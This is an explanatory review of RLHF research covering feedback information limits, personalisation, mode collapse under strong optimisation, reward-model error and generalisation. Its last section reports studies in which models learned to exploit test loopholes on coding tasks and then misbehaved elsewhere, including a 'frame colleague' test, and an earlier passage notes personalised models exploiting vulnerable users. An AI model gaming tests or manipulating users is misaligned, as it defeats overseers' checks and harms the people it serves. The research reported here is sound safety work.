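Cao concludes that adding labels alone can't overcome this limit, because the number of labels doesn't appear in the formula. But it couldn't appear in this set-up, where the learner sees one signal about each target before it must act, and every new training example comes with a new target. The set-up fits a chatbot that must answer a stranger after a single ambiguous request, but it fits much less well when people's values stay the same across many comparisons.

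If the target stays fixed, m independent labels can carry up to m times as much information as one. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one of 1,024 targets with certainty. Even very noisy labels lower the limit as they accumulate, but many are needed. A rater who answers a yes-or-no question correctly only 51% of the time supplies about 0.0003 bits per label, so 8 bits require at least 28,000 labels.

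Repetition fails only when different targets produce the same feedback to every available question. For example, if everyone always picks the answer they value more, the 51/49 population gives the same responses as one in which the 51% care strongly about A and the 49% are almost indifferent. Yet B is better on average in the first population, and A in the second. We therefore need to know which distinctions the feedback can reveal, and a single capacity figure doesn't show this.

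Cao pairs the lower limit with an upper limit on the failure rate and emphasises that the same capacity controls both. The upper limit adds a term to the training error, and at the largest complexity that Cao's formula allows, this term is at least $\sqrt{C/2}$, with C in natural units (1 bit is 0.69). This minimum is 0.59 for one bit of feedback and exceeds 1 above about 2.9 bits, at which point the upper limit no longer constrains the failure rate. Because the upper limit gets weaker as the feedback gets more informative, the combined interval is a poor guide to how much a developer would gain from better feedback.

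### What other kinds of feedback and rewards can recover

Some losses come from unrepresentative raters. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey by Casper, Davies and colleagues, classes this as a problem that developers can solve within RLHF, by choosing and training raters better, rather than one that would require a different method. If a population prefers B by 60 to 40 but 70% of the raters come from the group that prefers A, recruiting more varied raters or reweighting the existing ones corrects the ranking. This wouldn't help in the 51/49 example, because the raters already match the population.

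That example calls for richer feedback. Raters could say how much better the preferred answer is, or how much of something else they would give up to get it. The survey treats the tension between rich and efficient feedback as fundamental, since detailed annotations take more effort. Ratings also bring back the problem of comparing people, because one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". But even a crude measure of strength of preference would show that the 51% hardly care in this case.

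Personalisation removes the need to decide whether one group's preferences matter more. If the model can tell which group a user belongs to, it can give A to the first group and B to the second, which raises the average value to 0.796, compared with 0.745 for the best single answer. But if the error rate is the same in both groups, always giving B is better once the model misidentifies more than about 9% of users, because giving A to someone who wanted B loses so much value.

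Training a separate reward model for every user would take far too much data. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) instead learn a small set of base rewards from many people and represent each user's preferences as a weighted combination of those rewards. They report that about ten responses from a new user are enough to estimate the weights, and that real users preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

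The approach generalises to new users because most of the reward is common to everyone, but this also limits whose values the model can cover. If the base rewards measure brevity, warmth and technical detail, no combination of weights can express the values of someone who cares mainly about religious observance, and collecting more responses from that person wouldn't help. The developer would have to add a new base reward, using comparisons from people who share the concern.

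Another drawback of personalisation is that a model that can tell users apart can learn to exploit the vulnerable ones, as in the experiments with simulated users. The 67% figure measures approval, so we can't use it to tell whether an answer suits someone better or flatters them more skilfully.

Personalisation also can't settle disagreements about answers that affect other people. A model can match each user's preferred writing style, but it needs one rule for everyone on whether to help someone build a weapon or invade another person's privacy. *Position* suggests combining regional modules with a universal safety module, which separates the two kinds of question. Someone still has to decide what belongs in the universal module and how to weigh objections to it. Separate rewards for each group make those objections visible, while a single pooled reward hides them in an average. With either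 approach, the developer must choose between following the majority, maximising average welfare and protecting the worst-off group, and these three rules give three different policies in the 51/49 example.

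## Whether stronger optimisation narrows the views a model expresses

Even when a reward model correctly records that people are divided, training can produce a language model that expresses only one side's view. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B on a question of taste. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives A a reward higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. By the exponential formula, training multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by $1.5^{\beta}$. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives A 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98.3% of the time at β = 10.

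Because the result also depends on the reference policy, the table shows how often the trained model gives A from three different starting points:

| β | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 90% | Reference gives A 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 93.1% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 98.6% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 99.8% | 36.8% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 99.997% | 97.1% |

In the last column, stronger optimisation at first makes the model's answers more varied, because it promotes a view that the reference policy hardly ever expresses. The split is even at about β = 11, then becomes lopsided again as optimisation gets stronger. Stronger optimisation therefore doesn't always reduce variety, although enough of it turns any difference in reward into near-unanimity.

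### Preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, look for a training objective that would keep the 60/40 split regardless of the reference policy. They call a model preference-matching if it gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. Two answers with rewards of ln 1.5 and 0 would then have probabilities of 60% and 40%.

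They prove that this requires replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which is the average of −ln π(y) over the model's answers and measures how spread out they are. To show that this bonus is sufficient, let π* be the preference-matching model. Each reward equals ln π*(y) plus a constant, so average reward plus entropy equals a constant minus KL(π‖π*), which is highest when π = π*. The ordinary KL penalty has the same optimum only if β = 1 and the reference policy assigns every possible answer equal probability.

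No useful language model does that, and dropping the reference policy causes trouble because most strings of tokens are nonsense, and a reward model that wasn't trained on them can't be relied on to give them low scores. When Xiao and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model this way, its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is, token by token) was 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. They therefore kept the entropy bonus only for answers to which the reference policy assigns enough probability, and used the KL penalty for the rest.

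With this compromise, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model came closer to its reward model's preferences. At β = 1, the KL divergence between the reward model's predicted preference over two answers and the trained model's relative probabilities for them fell from 2.23 under ordinary RLHF to 1.57. Perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 and average length from 108 to 254 tokens. The reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method rewards entropy. These values are too small for whole answers of that length, so they are probably averages per token, in which case the longer answers would have more entropy in total.

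None of these numbers is a count of opinions. The theory has the same limitation, because it matches preferences between exact strings. Suppose opinion A has 10 possible phrasings and opinion B has 1,000, and every phrasing of A has a reward ln 1.5 higher than every phrasing of B. Preference matching gives each phrasing of A 1.5 times the probability of each phrasing of B, so the model expresses A only about 1.5% of the time. The KL penalty handles this better, because the reference policy's probabilities already account for the number of phrasings, but it also brings in the reference policy's opinions.

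Xiao and colleagues want a model to reproduce the split among raters only for questions without a single correct answer. If 60% of raters recognise a correct medical answer and 40% don't, a model that reproduces that split gives the wrong answer 40% of the time.

### Wording, opinions and requests

Studies of "diversity" often fail to distinguish between varied wording, varied opinions across repeated samples, and the ability to take a minority view on request. Varied wording is not evidence of value coverage, because a model could recommend A in a hundred ways without ever mentioning B.

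Varied opinions affect value coverage, mainly for an audience as a whole. If five people ask the 60/40 model the same question, the chance that at least one of them hears the case for B is 92%. With the 98.3% model, it is 8%. The difference matters if people use models to survey the arguments on a question, or if millions of readers get their first impression of an issue from the same model.

People who want an answer that suits them benefit more from a model that understands what they want than from one that varies its answers at random. Suppose 60% of users want A and 40% want B, and the model can't tell them apart. Always giving A satisfies 60% of users, while giving A 60% of the time and B otherwise satisfies only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that gives B to everyone who asks for it, and A to the rest, could satisfy all users, although it might express only A when nobody states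 a preference.

The ability to take a minority view on request is thus the most important of these properties for individual users, and strong optimisation needn't weaken it. If a user asks for an argument for B, raters who judge how well the answer meets the request should prefer one that argues for B, so a larger β would make the model more likely to argue for it.

### Opinion surveys

Early evidence came from comparing models' answers to opinion questions with the public's. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, who found that models often gave the dominant opinion more than 99% of the probability. In a 2024 study, Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models matched human response distributions less well than pretrained ones did.

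*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) repeated this comparison with three newer model families. For each question, it compared the model's probabilities for the valid answers with the target distribution, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. On GlobalOQA, a set of opinion-survey questions, post-training raised the divergence from 0.094 to 0.270 for Gemma 3, from 0.088 to 0.274 for Qwen3, and from 0.108 to 0.163 for Llama 3.1. For comparison, the divergence between a 60/40 split and a 98.3/1.7 split is 0.13 with natural logarithms or 0.19 with base-2 logarithms. The measure ignores probability placed on invalid answers, which helped the pretrained models because they put only about half of their probability on valid ones.

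The same researchers tested whether models could adapt to a particular person. In one test, a model was given some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and had to predict the next one. Post-training barely changed Gemma's accuracy, which went from 42.1% to 40.4%, but the geometric average of the probability it gave to the person's real answer fell from about 22% to 1.7% (calculated from the reported losses of 1.50 and 4.10). The post-trained model was nearly as good at picking the likeliest answer but gave far too little probability to the others. For Llama, the average fell only from 21% to 17%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how a developer trains the model.

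Across all the tasks that required models to infer a person's views from examples, post-training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and improved it in 7. Inferring views this way is harder than following a plain request to argue for an unpopular position. The comparisons also used finished models, whose post-training includes much more than optimisation against a preference reward, so the results don't establish how much of the loss is due to β.

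### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its re-test

The best-known recent study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), looks at open-ended writing instead of opinions. It took 100 requests that real users had sent to chatbots, such as one for a motto for a self-help page, and sampled 50 answers to each from every model. It then measured how similar the answers' embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. For 79% of model-request combinations, the average similarity between a model's own answers was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two models from the same developer returned an identical motto.

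Jiang and colleagues give a reference similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but it comes from random pairs of answers, which mostly respond to different requests. It doesn't show how similar answers to the same request would be if they expressed different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for pairs of answers that met both conditions, using responses from 43 of the original models. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. So some convergence remains, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request in a similar style.

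Schaeffer and colleagues also sampled 750 metaphors about time from 15 more recent models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A language model labelled what each response compared time to, and 80.5% of the responses included a river, compared with 90.2% for the older models, which had a slightly different prompt. The responses concentrate strongly on one idea, though time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested. It also isn't clear that people's metaphors would be more varied, since the river is an ancient metaphor for time. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect one, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

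These results bear only indirectly on value coverage, because a model can repeat a metaphor without suppressing an opinion. *Artificial Hivemind* also reports a more relevant experiment, in which 25 people judged each answer or pair of answers. Reward models agreed less with the average human rating when the answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because any noisy score correlates less well with quality among answers of nearly equal quality. But strong optimisation would still amplify the reward models' errors, just as it amplifies a 60/40 split.

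### Rival explanations

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few likely answers, and researchers disagree about its cause. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it begins in the data because annotators prefer familiar, typical text. Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method from 2025, is based on the same explanation.

Under the exponential formula, stronger optimisation would amplify raters' preference for typical text. Suppose two answers are equally good and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%. With equal rewards, the split stays at 70/30 for every β. If raters add a bonus of 0.2 times the logarithm of an answer's reference probability, the odds become (7/3) raised to the power 1 + 0.2β, and at β = 10 the more typical answer gets 92.7%. To test this explanation, researchers could show raters pairs of equal quality and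 check whether they favour the answer with the higher reference probability. They could then correct the labels for this bias and retrain at the same β. If typicality bias is the main cause, the retrained model should keep most of the variety.

Other researchers blame the training objective. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues titled their paper *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilising reinforcement learning, argues that the usual KL penalty penalises a model for producing answers that are unlikely under the reference policy but not for dropping valid ones. This is nearly right, because the penalty for dropping a rare view is very small. If a model drops a view with a 2% share and keeps the others in proportion, the KL divergence is −ln(0.98), or about 0.02. At β = 10, the penalty is 0.002 units of reward, so even a tiny advantage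 for the remaining views outweighs it.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under KL regularisation, the optimal policy gives every answer some probability if the reference policy does. This seems to show that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, but the theorem holds whether an answer's probability is 40% or one in a billion, so a model can satisfy it and still almost never give some answers.

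At the exact optimum, the objective favours one answer over another only if their rewards differ. A direct test of the objective would therefore check whether optimisation changes the relative proportions of answers with equal rewards. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies a setting where every output is either valid or invalid, gives a reason to expect such changes when β is large. They may occur because a real model may be unable to represent the exact optimum, and the best policy it can represent may be much narrower.

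For example, suppose the reference policy gives two valid answers 25% of the time each and an invalid one 50% of the time. The trained model can either always give the first valid answer, or split evenly between the two valid ones but give the invalid one 5% of the time. The varied policy has an expected reward of 0.95 and a KL divergence of 0.49 from the reference policy, compared with 1 and 1.39 for the narrow policy. The varied policy is better until β reaches about 18, after which the narrow one is better. Stronger optimisation causes the collapse here, but only because the model can't be both varied and accurate.

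To isolate the effect of optimisation strength, an experiment has to change β and nothing else. Xiao and colleagues come close with their Llama 2 runs. Under ordinary RLHF, they report an entropy of 1.05 at β = 1, 1.01 at β = 2 and 0.92 at β = 10. Entropy fell as expected, but only modestly for a tenfold increase in strength, and it measures how predictable the text is rather than the range of views expressed.

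*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) suggests that the data also matter a great deal. It measured output diversity on 15 tasks in 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model family with published checkpoints from every stage of training. Two branches of the family had the same sequence of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning but used different data. They lost different amounts of diversity, which the training method alone can't explain. The data and the training method can both contribute, however, since a bias in the data creates a gap in reward and a larger β amplifies it.

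### What restores diversity, and at what cost

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor request on all 15 models and 12 topics. The most effective one told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. It raised the effective rank of the pooled responses, roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary, from 44 to 120. But under the strongest rewordings, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, although the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. The share of responses that the labelling model couldn't classify rose from 20% to about 40%. The study didn't measure quality, so some of the added variety may be obscurity.

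Verbalized Sampling asks the model for several answers with a probability for each and then draws one at random from the list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each from GPT-4o, the original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached 77.6% coverage, compared with 92.8% for the plain request. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 89.3% and 92.4%. The model generates the probabilities as text, so for questions of opinion they may not match the public's views.

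A more fundamental approach is to change the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes rare good outcomes more rewarding. Training then settles where probabilities are proportional to rewards. Each update has to treat the probability in the denominator as fixed, because otherwise the average scaled reward is the sum of all the rewards, whatever the model does. The method suits rewards with a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry rewards lack. With rewards of ln 1.5 and 0, A would get all the probability. Using $e^{r}$ as the reward instead gives 1.5 and 1, which restores the 60/40 split.

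*Spectrum Tuning* introduces a method of the same name that does not maximise a reward. Sorensen and colleagues gathered more than 90 tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as survey responses from different people, and fine-tuned pretrained models to predict the outputs one after another. If 60% of the examples are A, the best prediction gives A a 60% probability, so more training doesn't push the model towards 100%.

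The table shows large gains, averaged over three model families. "Distinct valid outputs" is the number of such outputs in 100 attempts when the prompt contains only a task description.

| Version of the model | Divergence from target distributions | Distinct valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.228 | 11.7 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 0.069 | 36.7 |

Spectrum-tuned models were, however, less reliable than instruction-tuned ones. They produced valid outputs somewhat more than 60% of the time, compared with more than 70% for instruction-tuned models, and generally did worse on standard tests of ability. They also often ignored precise instructions such as a word limit. On one of two sets of open-ended chat requests, they did no better than pretrained models that had seen a few examples.

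In one variant, Sorensen and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned models instead of the pretrained ones. The average divergence was again 0.069, and the models produced 33.4 distinct valid outputs. Ordinary post-training had evidently not destroyed the information needed to match a range of opinions, since a fairly small amount of further training recovered it. This doesn't show that a model can match a range of opinions while keeping all the benefits of strong preference optimisation.

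### Training on one weighting of several goals

Developers often combine several goals, such as helpfulness and caution, into one reward. In Gans's setup, each possible answer has a score for every goal, and training combines these scores using one set of weights. The weights that matter in use are uncertain, and with some probability they favour a different best answer. Gans proves that, for a large enough β, the trained model does worse on average than a selector that picks the best answer after the weights in use are known. The proof relies on a strongly optimised model almost always giving the best answer for the training weights, which falls short by a fixed amount whenever the other weights apply.

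As stated, the theorem doesn't show that strength causes the loss. The selector has access to the weights and the model doesn't, so under these assumptions the selector outperforms the model at every β, and even outperforms the untrained reference policy. To see the effect of strength, we need to give both models the same selector and limit it to answers they actually produce.

Suppose a bold answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for caution, while a careful one scores 0.4 and 0.9. Training weights helpfulness at 70% and caution at 30%, so the bold answer is worth 0.72 and the careful one 0.55. In use, half the users have these weights and half have the reverse, under which the bold answer is worth 0.48 and the careful one 0.75. The reference policy gives both answers equally often. The last column shows the average value if the model produces four answers and a selector that knows the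 user's weights picks the best:

| β | Share of careful answers | Value of a single answer | Value of the best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.625 | 0.721 |
| 10 | 15% | 0.608 | 0.666 |
| 30 | 0.6% | 0.600 | 0.603 |

A selector with access to every answer would achieve 0.735, and the unoptimised model comes close to this with four attempts. Under strong optimisation (β = 30), the careful answer almost never appears, so the selector lacks the alternatives it needs and knowing the user's weights hardly helps.

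The example favours the reference policy because both of its answers are good. If most of its answers were poor, all four attempts might be poor, and some preference training would improve the available answers before further training narrowed them. Gans also points out that sampling and comparing several answers takes time and computing power, so building the preferences into the model can be worthwhile.

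The theorem assumes that the model doesn't know the weights when it answers. If the prompt states them, and raters judge each answer by the stated weights, the bold answer has the highest reward for one group of users and the careful answer for the other. Raising β then improves the results for both groups, and the average approaches 0.735 with a single answer for each group.

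## Whether stronger optimisation generalises worse

Stronger optimisation might harm generalisation in two ways. It might make the reward model less accurate on the answers that training makes common, or make the trained model behave worse on new prompts.

### Small average errors and large losses

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on data like its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, is about the mismatch between this error and regret, the true value lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one.

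Suppose rewards and true values lie between 0 and 1, and the best answer is worth 0.9. A reward model scores every answer correctly except one harmful answer, which is worth 0 but gets a score of 1. If that answer makes up one in a thousand answers in the data, the average error is 0.001. Without a KL penalty, an optimiser will still give the harmful answer every time, so the regret is 0.9, or 900 times the average error.

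A low enough average error would prevent this. When the optimiser picks a worse answer over the best one, the reward model's errors on those two answers must add up to at least the regret. If every answer makes up at least a share p of the data, these two errors contribute at least p times the regret to the average error ε, so the regret can't exceed ε/p. For language models, p is too small for this guarantee to be useful. Twenty independent choices between two wordings produce about a million different answers, and the rarest of them can't make up more than a millionth of the data. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would then require an average error below one ten-millionth.

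A KL penalty changes the condition. With rewards between 0 and 1, the exponential formula can't multiply any answer's probability by more than $e^{\beta}$, because the reward factor is at most $e^{\beta}$ and the total $Z_\beta$ is at least 1. If the data come from the reference policy, the reward model's average error on the trained model's answers is therefore at most $e^{\beta}\varepsilon$, however rare some answers are. The same limit applies to the answers of an ideal model, which is what training on the true values at the same β would have produced. Together, these limits imply that the trained model falls short of the ideal one by at most

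$$2\,e^{\beta}\,\varepsilon$$

when we judge both by average true value minus the KL penalty. With an average error of 0.001, this comes to 0.005 at β = 1, 0.04 at β = 3 and 0.30 at β = 5. By β = 7 it exceeds 2, which is more than the two models could possibly differ by, so it no longer rules anything out.

The result can be much better than this worst case. Suppose the reference policy gives a mediocre answer worth 0.5 89.9% of the time, a good one worth 0.9 10% of the time, and the harmful one the remaining 0.1%. Average true value rises from 0.54 to 0.84 at β = 20, which is well above the point where the guarantee stops holding. It then falls to 0.36 at β = 50.

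At β = 50 the harmful answer makes up 60% of the model's output. If raters compared a fresh sample of its answers, the reward model's average error would be 0.6 instead of 0.001, which would be easy to notice. Stronger optimisation can therefore make a reward model generalise worse even if the reward model does not change. Chi-squared penalties limit this shift in output more directly, but developers still need to check the reward model on the answers the optimised model gives.

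### New prompts when the reward is correct

Even with a perfect reward, a model may perform worse on new prompts. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, isolate this problem by assuming that the true reward is available during training for any answer to the n training prompts. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer. Under these assumptions, the upper bound on the trained model's shortfall on new prompts from the same source shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so using four times as many prompts roughly halves it. The number of features doesn't affect this rate.

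The result depends on a feature-coverage condition. The possible answers to each training prompt differ in some features. Pooling these differences over all the training prompts gives the directions in which training can adjust the model. The condition requires the features of every answer to every prompt, including prompts outside the training set, to lie within those directions, apart from a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

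Li and colleagues' assumption is demanding. Suppose one feature records whether an answer admits that a tool has failed, and varies only on prompts where a tool does fail. If one prompt in a thousand is like this, a random training set of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained on such a set can't learn how much this honesty matters, and the remainder is as large as the feature itself. The assumption excludes such training sets, so the theorem in effect guarantees good behaviour on new prompts if they raise no considerations that were missing from the old ones.

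Optimisation strength hardly appears in the theorem, because Li and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 1 and absorb any other value into the size of the reward. Undoing this step brings β back into the constants. In the first section's example, answer A has reward 0 and answer B has reward 1. If every prompt offers this choice, the main term of the limit is about 115 times larger at β = 10 than at β = 1, so the same guarantee needs about 13,000 times as many prompts. This weaker guarantee doesn't show that generalisation gets worse as β rises. The actual shortfall in the example is zero at both strengths, because there is only one weight to learn and a single prompt is enough to learn it.

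More training steps improve the guarantee, whereas in standard results for this kind of optimisation problem, extra steps make a learner less stable. The improvement is slow. With 1,000 prompts, ordinary gradient ascent needs about a million steps to match the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate, and the stochastic version that resembles real training needs about a trillion. Simulations with 24 and 32 features agreed with the predicted rate, but they also used the correct reward. The theorem is therefore evidence that optimisation by itself needn't harm generalisation to similar prompts, but it doesn't cover wrong rewards or new kinds of prompt.

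### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) tested models on a new kind of prompt. It compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model: one given supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, the same model with best-of-16, and one trained further with RLHF.

For the first task, summarisation, they trained on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and 64,000 human comparisons, using PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05 (β = 20). They then tested the models on news articles. For the second task, following instructions, they took existing models from AlpacaFarm and used two new test sets. AlpacaEval contains instructions from a variety of other datasets, and Sequential Instructions, which is harder, contains requests with several steps each. GPT-4 judged how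 often each model's answer beat a reference answer.

| New test set | Methods from best to worst | Drop compared with familiar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, fine-tuning | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, fine-tuning | Similar for all three |
| Sequential Instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, fine-tuning | Much smaller for RLHF |

RLHF stayed ahead of fine-tuning on all three new test sets, and its lead grew on the hardest. The fine-tuned model is the reference policy in RLHF, so it corresponds to β = 0. If more optimisation always damaged generalisation, as a simple reading of the trade-off claim implies, RLHF should have lost some of its lead on these unfamiliar prompts.

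How strongly the results favour RLHF depends on the measure. Suppose a fine-tuned model's win rate falls from 40% to 30% on new prompts, while an RLHF model's falls from 60% to 48%. The RLHF model has the larger drop, but users would still prefer it on both sets. Kirk and colleagues call their results mixed on measures that adjust for performance on familiar prompts, because RLHF had a clear advantage only under the largest shift. For choosing a model to deploy, absolute performance on new prompts matters more.

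The experiment is also a limited test of optimisation strength. It mainly compares no optimisation with one moderate setting, which Kirk and colleagues chose partly to avoid overoptimisation, so true quality could still fall under stronger optimisation. RLHF also learned from comparisons that supervised fine-tuning never used, which may account for some of its lead. RLHF models tended to give longer answers to instructions, which would inflate their win rates if GPT-4 favours length.

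The summarisation test is somewhat reassuring about reward models. The reward model predicted human choices between summaries with 75.8% accuracy on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news articles. People agree with each other less often about the news summaries, so Kirk and colleagues think the reward model may have become almost no worse at judging summaries. Best-of-16's performance also fell by the same amount as the fine-tuned model's, whereas a failing reward model should have made its drop larger. But best-of-16 is light optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 1.8, so the test includes few of the rare answers that strong optimisation produces.

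#### Variety and later comparisons

RLHF performed better but produced less varied outputs. When Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each post, the RLHF model's summaries differed less in wording and meaning than the fine-tuned model's, though a measure based on logical contradictions showed no meaningful difference. Strengthening the KL penalty lowered both performance and diversity. Diversity can't keep falling as the penalty grows, because a strong enough penalty would leave the more varied fine-tuned model unchanged. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also observed that the entropy of responses fell continuously during RLHF.

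Good generalisation doesn't seem to require the loss of diversity that Kirk and colleagues found. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) added a reward for novelty and reported more varied answers than ordinary RLHF at comparable quality. The same models also scored higher on MT-Bench, a benchmark outside the training distribution, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Much of the later debate about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning concerns reasoning tasks rather than human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) studied how models handle new combinations of familiar elements, and found that models trained with reinforcement learning were less prone to copying frequent training patterns than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. It also reviews work in which training on geometry helped with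 algebra, and training on software changes helped with other software tasks.

Other papers argue that such comparisons have been unfair to supervised fine-tuning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that some trained for only a short time, used examples of uneven quality or relied on small, early models. Many also measured whether a model kept its old abilities, not whether it acquired new ones that generalise. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports strong generalisation from ordinary supervised fine-tuning once the prompts are varied and the examples include written reasoning. These objections weaken the idea that reinforcement learning has a special advantage, but they don't support the claim that optimising a reward makes generalisation worse.

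### When high training reward predicts bad behaviour elsewhere

A real model uses the same parameters to answer all prompts, so training on some prompts can improve or worsen its answers to others. The exponential formula can't predict this effect because it treats each prompt separately.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model in which stronger optimisation worsens generalisation. They first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on transcripts of two invented characters, Alice and Bob, answering multiple-choice questions. Each question carried a label, A or B. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while Bob did the reverse. The fine-tuned model introduced itself as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, whichever label it saw.

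They then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only and rewarded correct answers. Across five runs, average accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A but fell from 40% to zero under label B on the same questions. The model had kept the ability to answer them but had learned to behave like Alice.

To explain this, Barzdukas and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies and let training change only how often it uses each one. If we add a KL penalty to this picture, the optimum multiplies each policy's weight by the exponential of β times its average training reward. Suppose Alice and Bob each get 60% of answers right when they don't refuse:

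| β | Share of answers given as Alice | Accuracy under label A | Accuracy under label B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 65% | 39% | 21% |
| 5 | 95% | 57% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 60% | 0.1% |

Here stronger optimisation does generalise worse at every step. The first and last rows also match preliminary runs in which accuracy under label A rose from 30% to 60%. (Those runs sampled answers at random. The main experiment always took the likeliest token, which exaggerates any small imbalance between the two characters.)

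The covariance identity implies that, as β increases, such a mixture's performance on new prompts changes at a rate equal to the covariance between that performance and training reward across the policies. Stronger optimisation therefore worsens generalisation if the policies with the highest training reward do badly on new prompts, and improves it if they do well. Barzdukas and colleagues made the covariance negative by design. Kirk and colleagues' results are what one would expect from a positive covariance, for instance if the habits that produce good summaries of Reddit posts also produce good summaries of news articles.

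At the KL-penalised optimum, policies that earn equal training rewards keep their original proportions. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that simple gradient ascent on the mixture weights instead widens the lead of whichever policy was more common at the start. A policy that fails on new prompts could therefore come to dominate the mixture if it started out more common, even though it earned no more reward in training.

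Two larger experiments resemble problems that a developer might face. In the first, the model was a mixture of 20 policies, each of which answered questions under three of six labels and refused under the rest. After training on labels A, D and F, accuracy was about 60% on those labels and zero on the other three. In the second, the labels were years, and each policy refused questions dated after its cutoff. Training on 2025 questions shifted the model to the policy with a 2025 cutoff, and further training on 2026 questions shifted it to the policy with a 2026 cutoff. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. Regular retraining on recent tasks would therefore look successful each time, even though the model would still fail on the next year's tasks.

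The collapse also occurred with three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when two different question sets replaced the artificial labels. However, the researchers planted the policies themselves and rewarded correct answers instead of preferred ones. They present the result as proof that a model can succeed in training and still fail to generalise. The result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary preference training.

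### Reward hacking that spreads to other tasks

Bad behaviour learned in training can also generalise. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. The rewards came from automated tests, so the findings apply to preference training only by analogy.

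Researchers outside Anthropic couldn't repeat the experiment on Claude without access to its weights and training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), using two sizes each of the open models Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The models were given programming problems in an environment with deliberate loopholes that let them pass the tests without a real solution. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the loopholes, and the prompt didn't mention them.

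With the prompts, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. With the documents alone, only the Olmo models did, and their rates of misbehaviour varied a good deal between runs:

| Model and run | Overall misbehaviour | Misbehaviour on the "frame colleague" test |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
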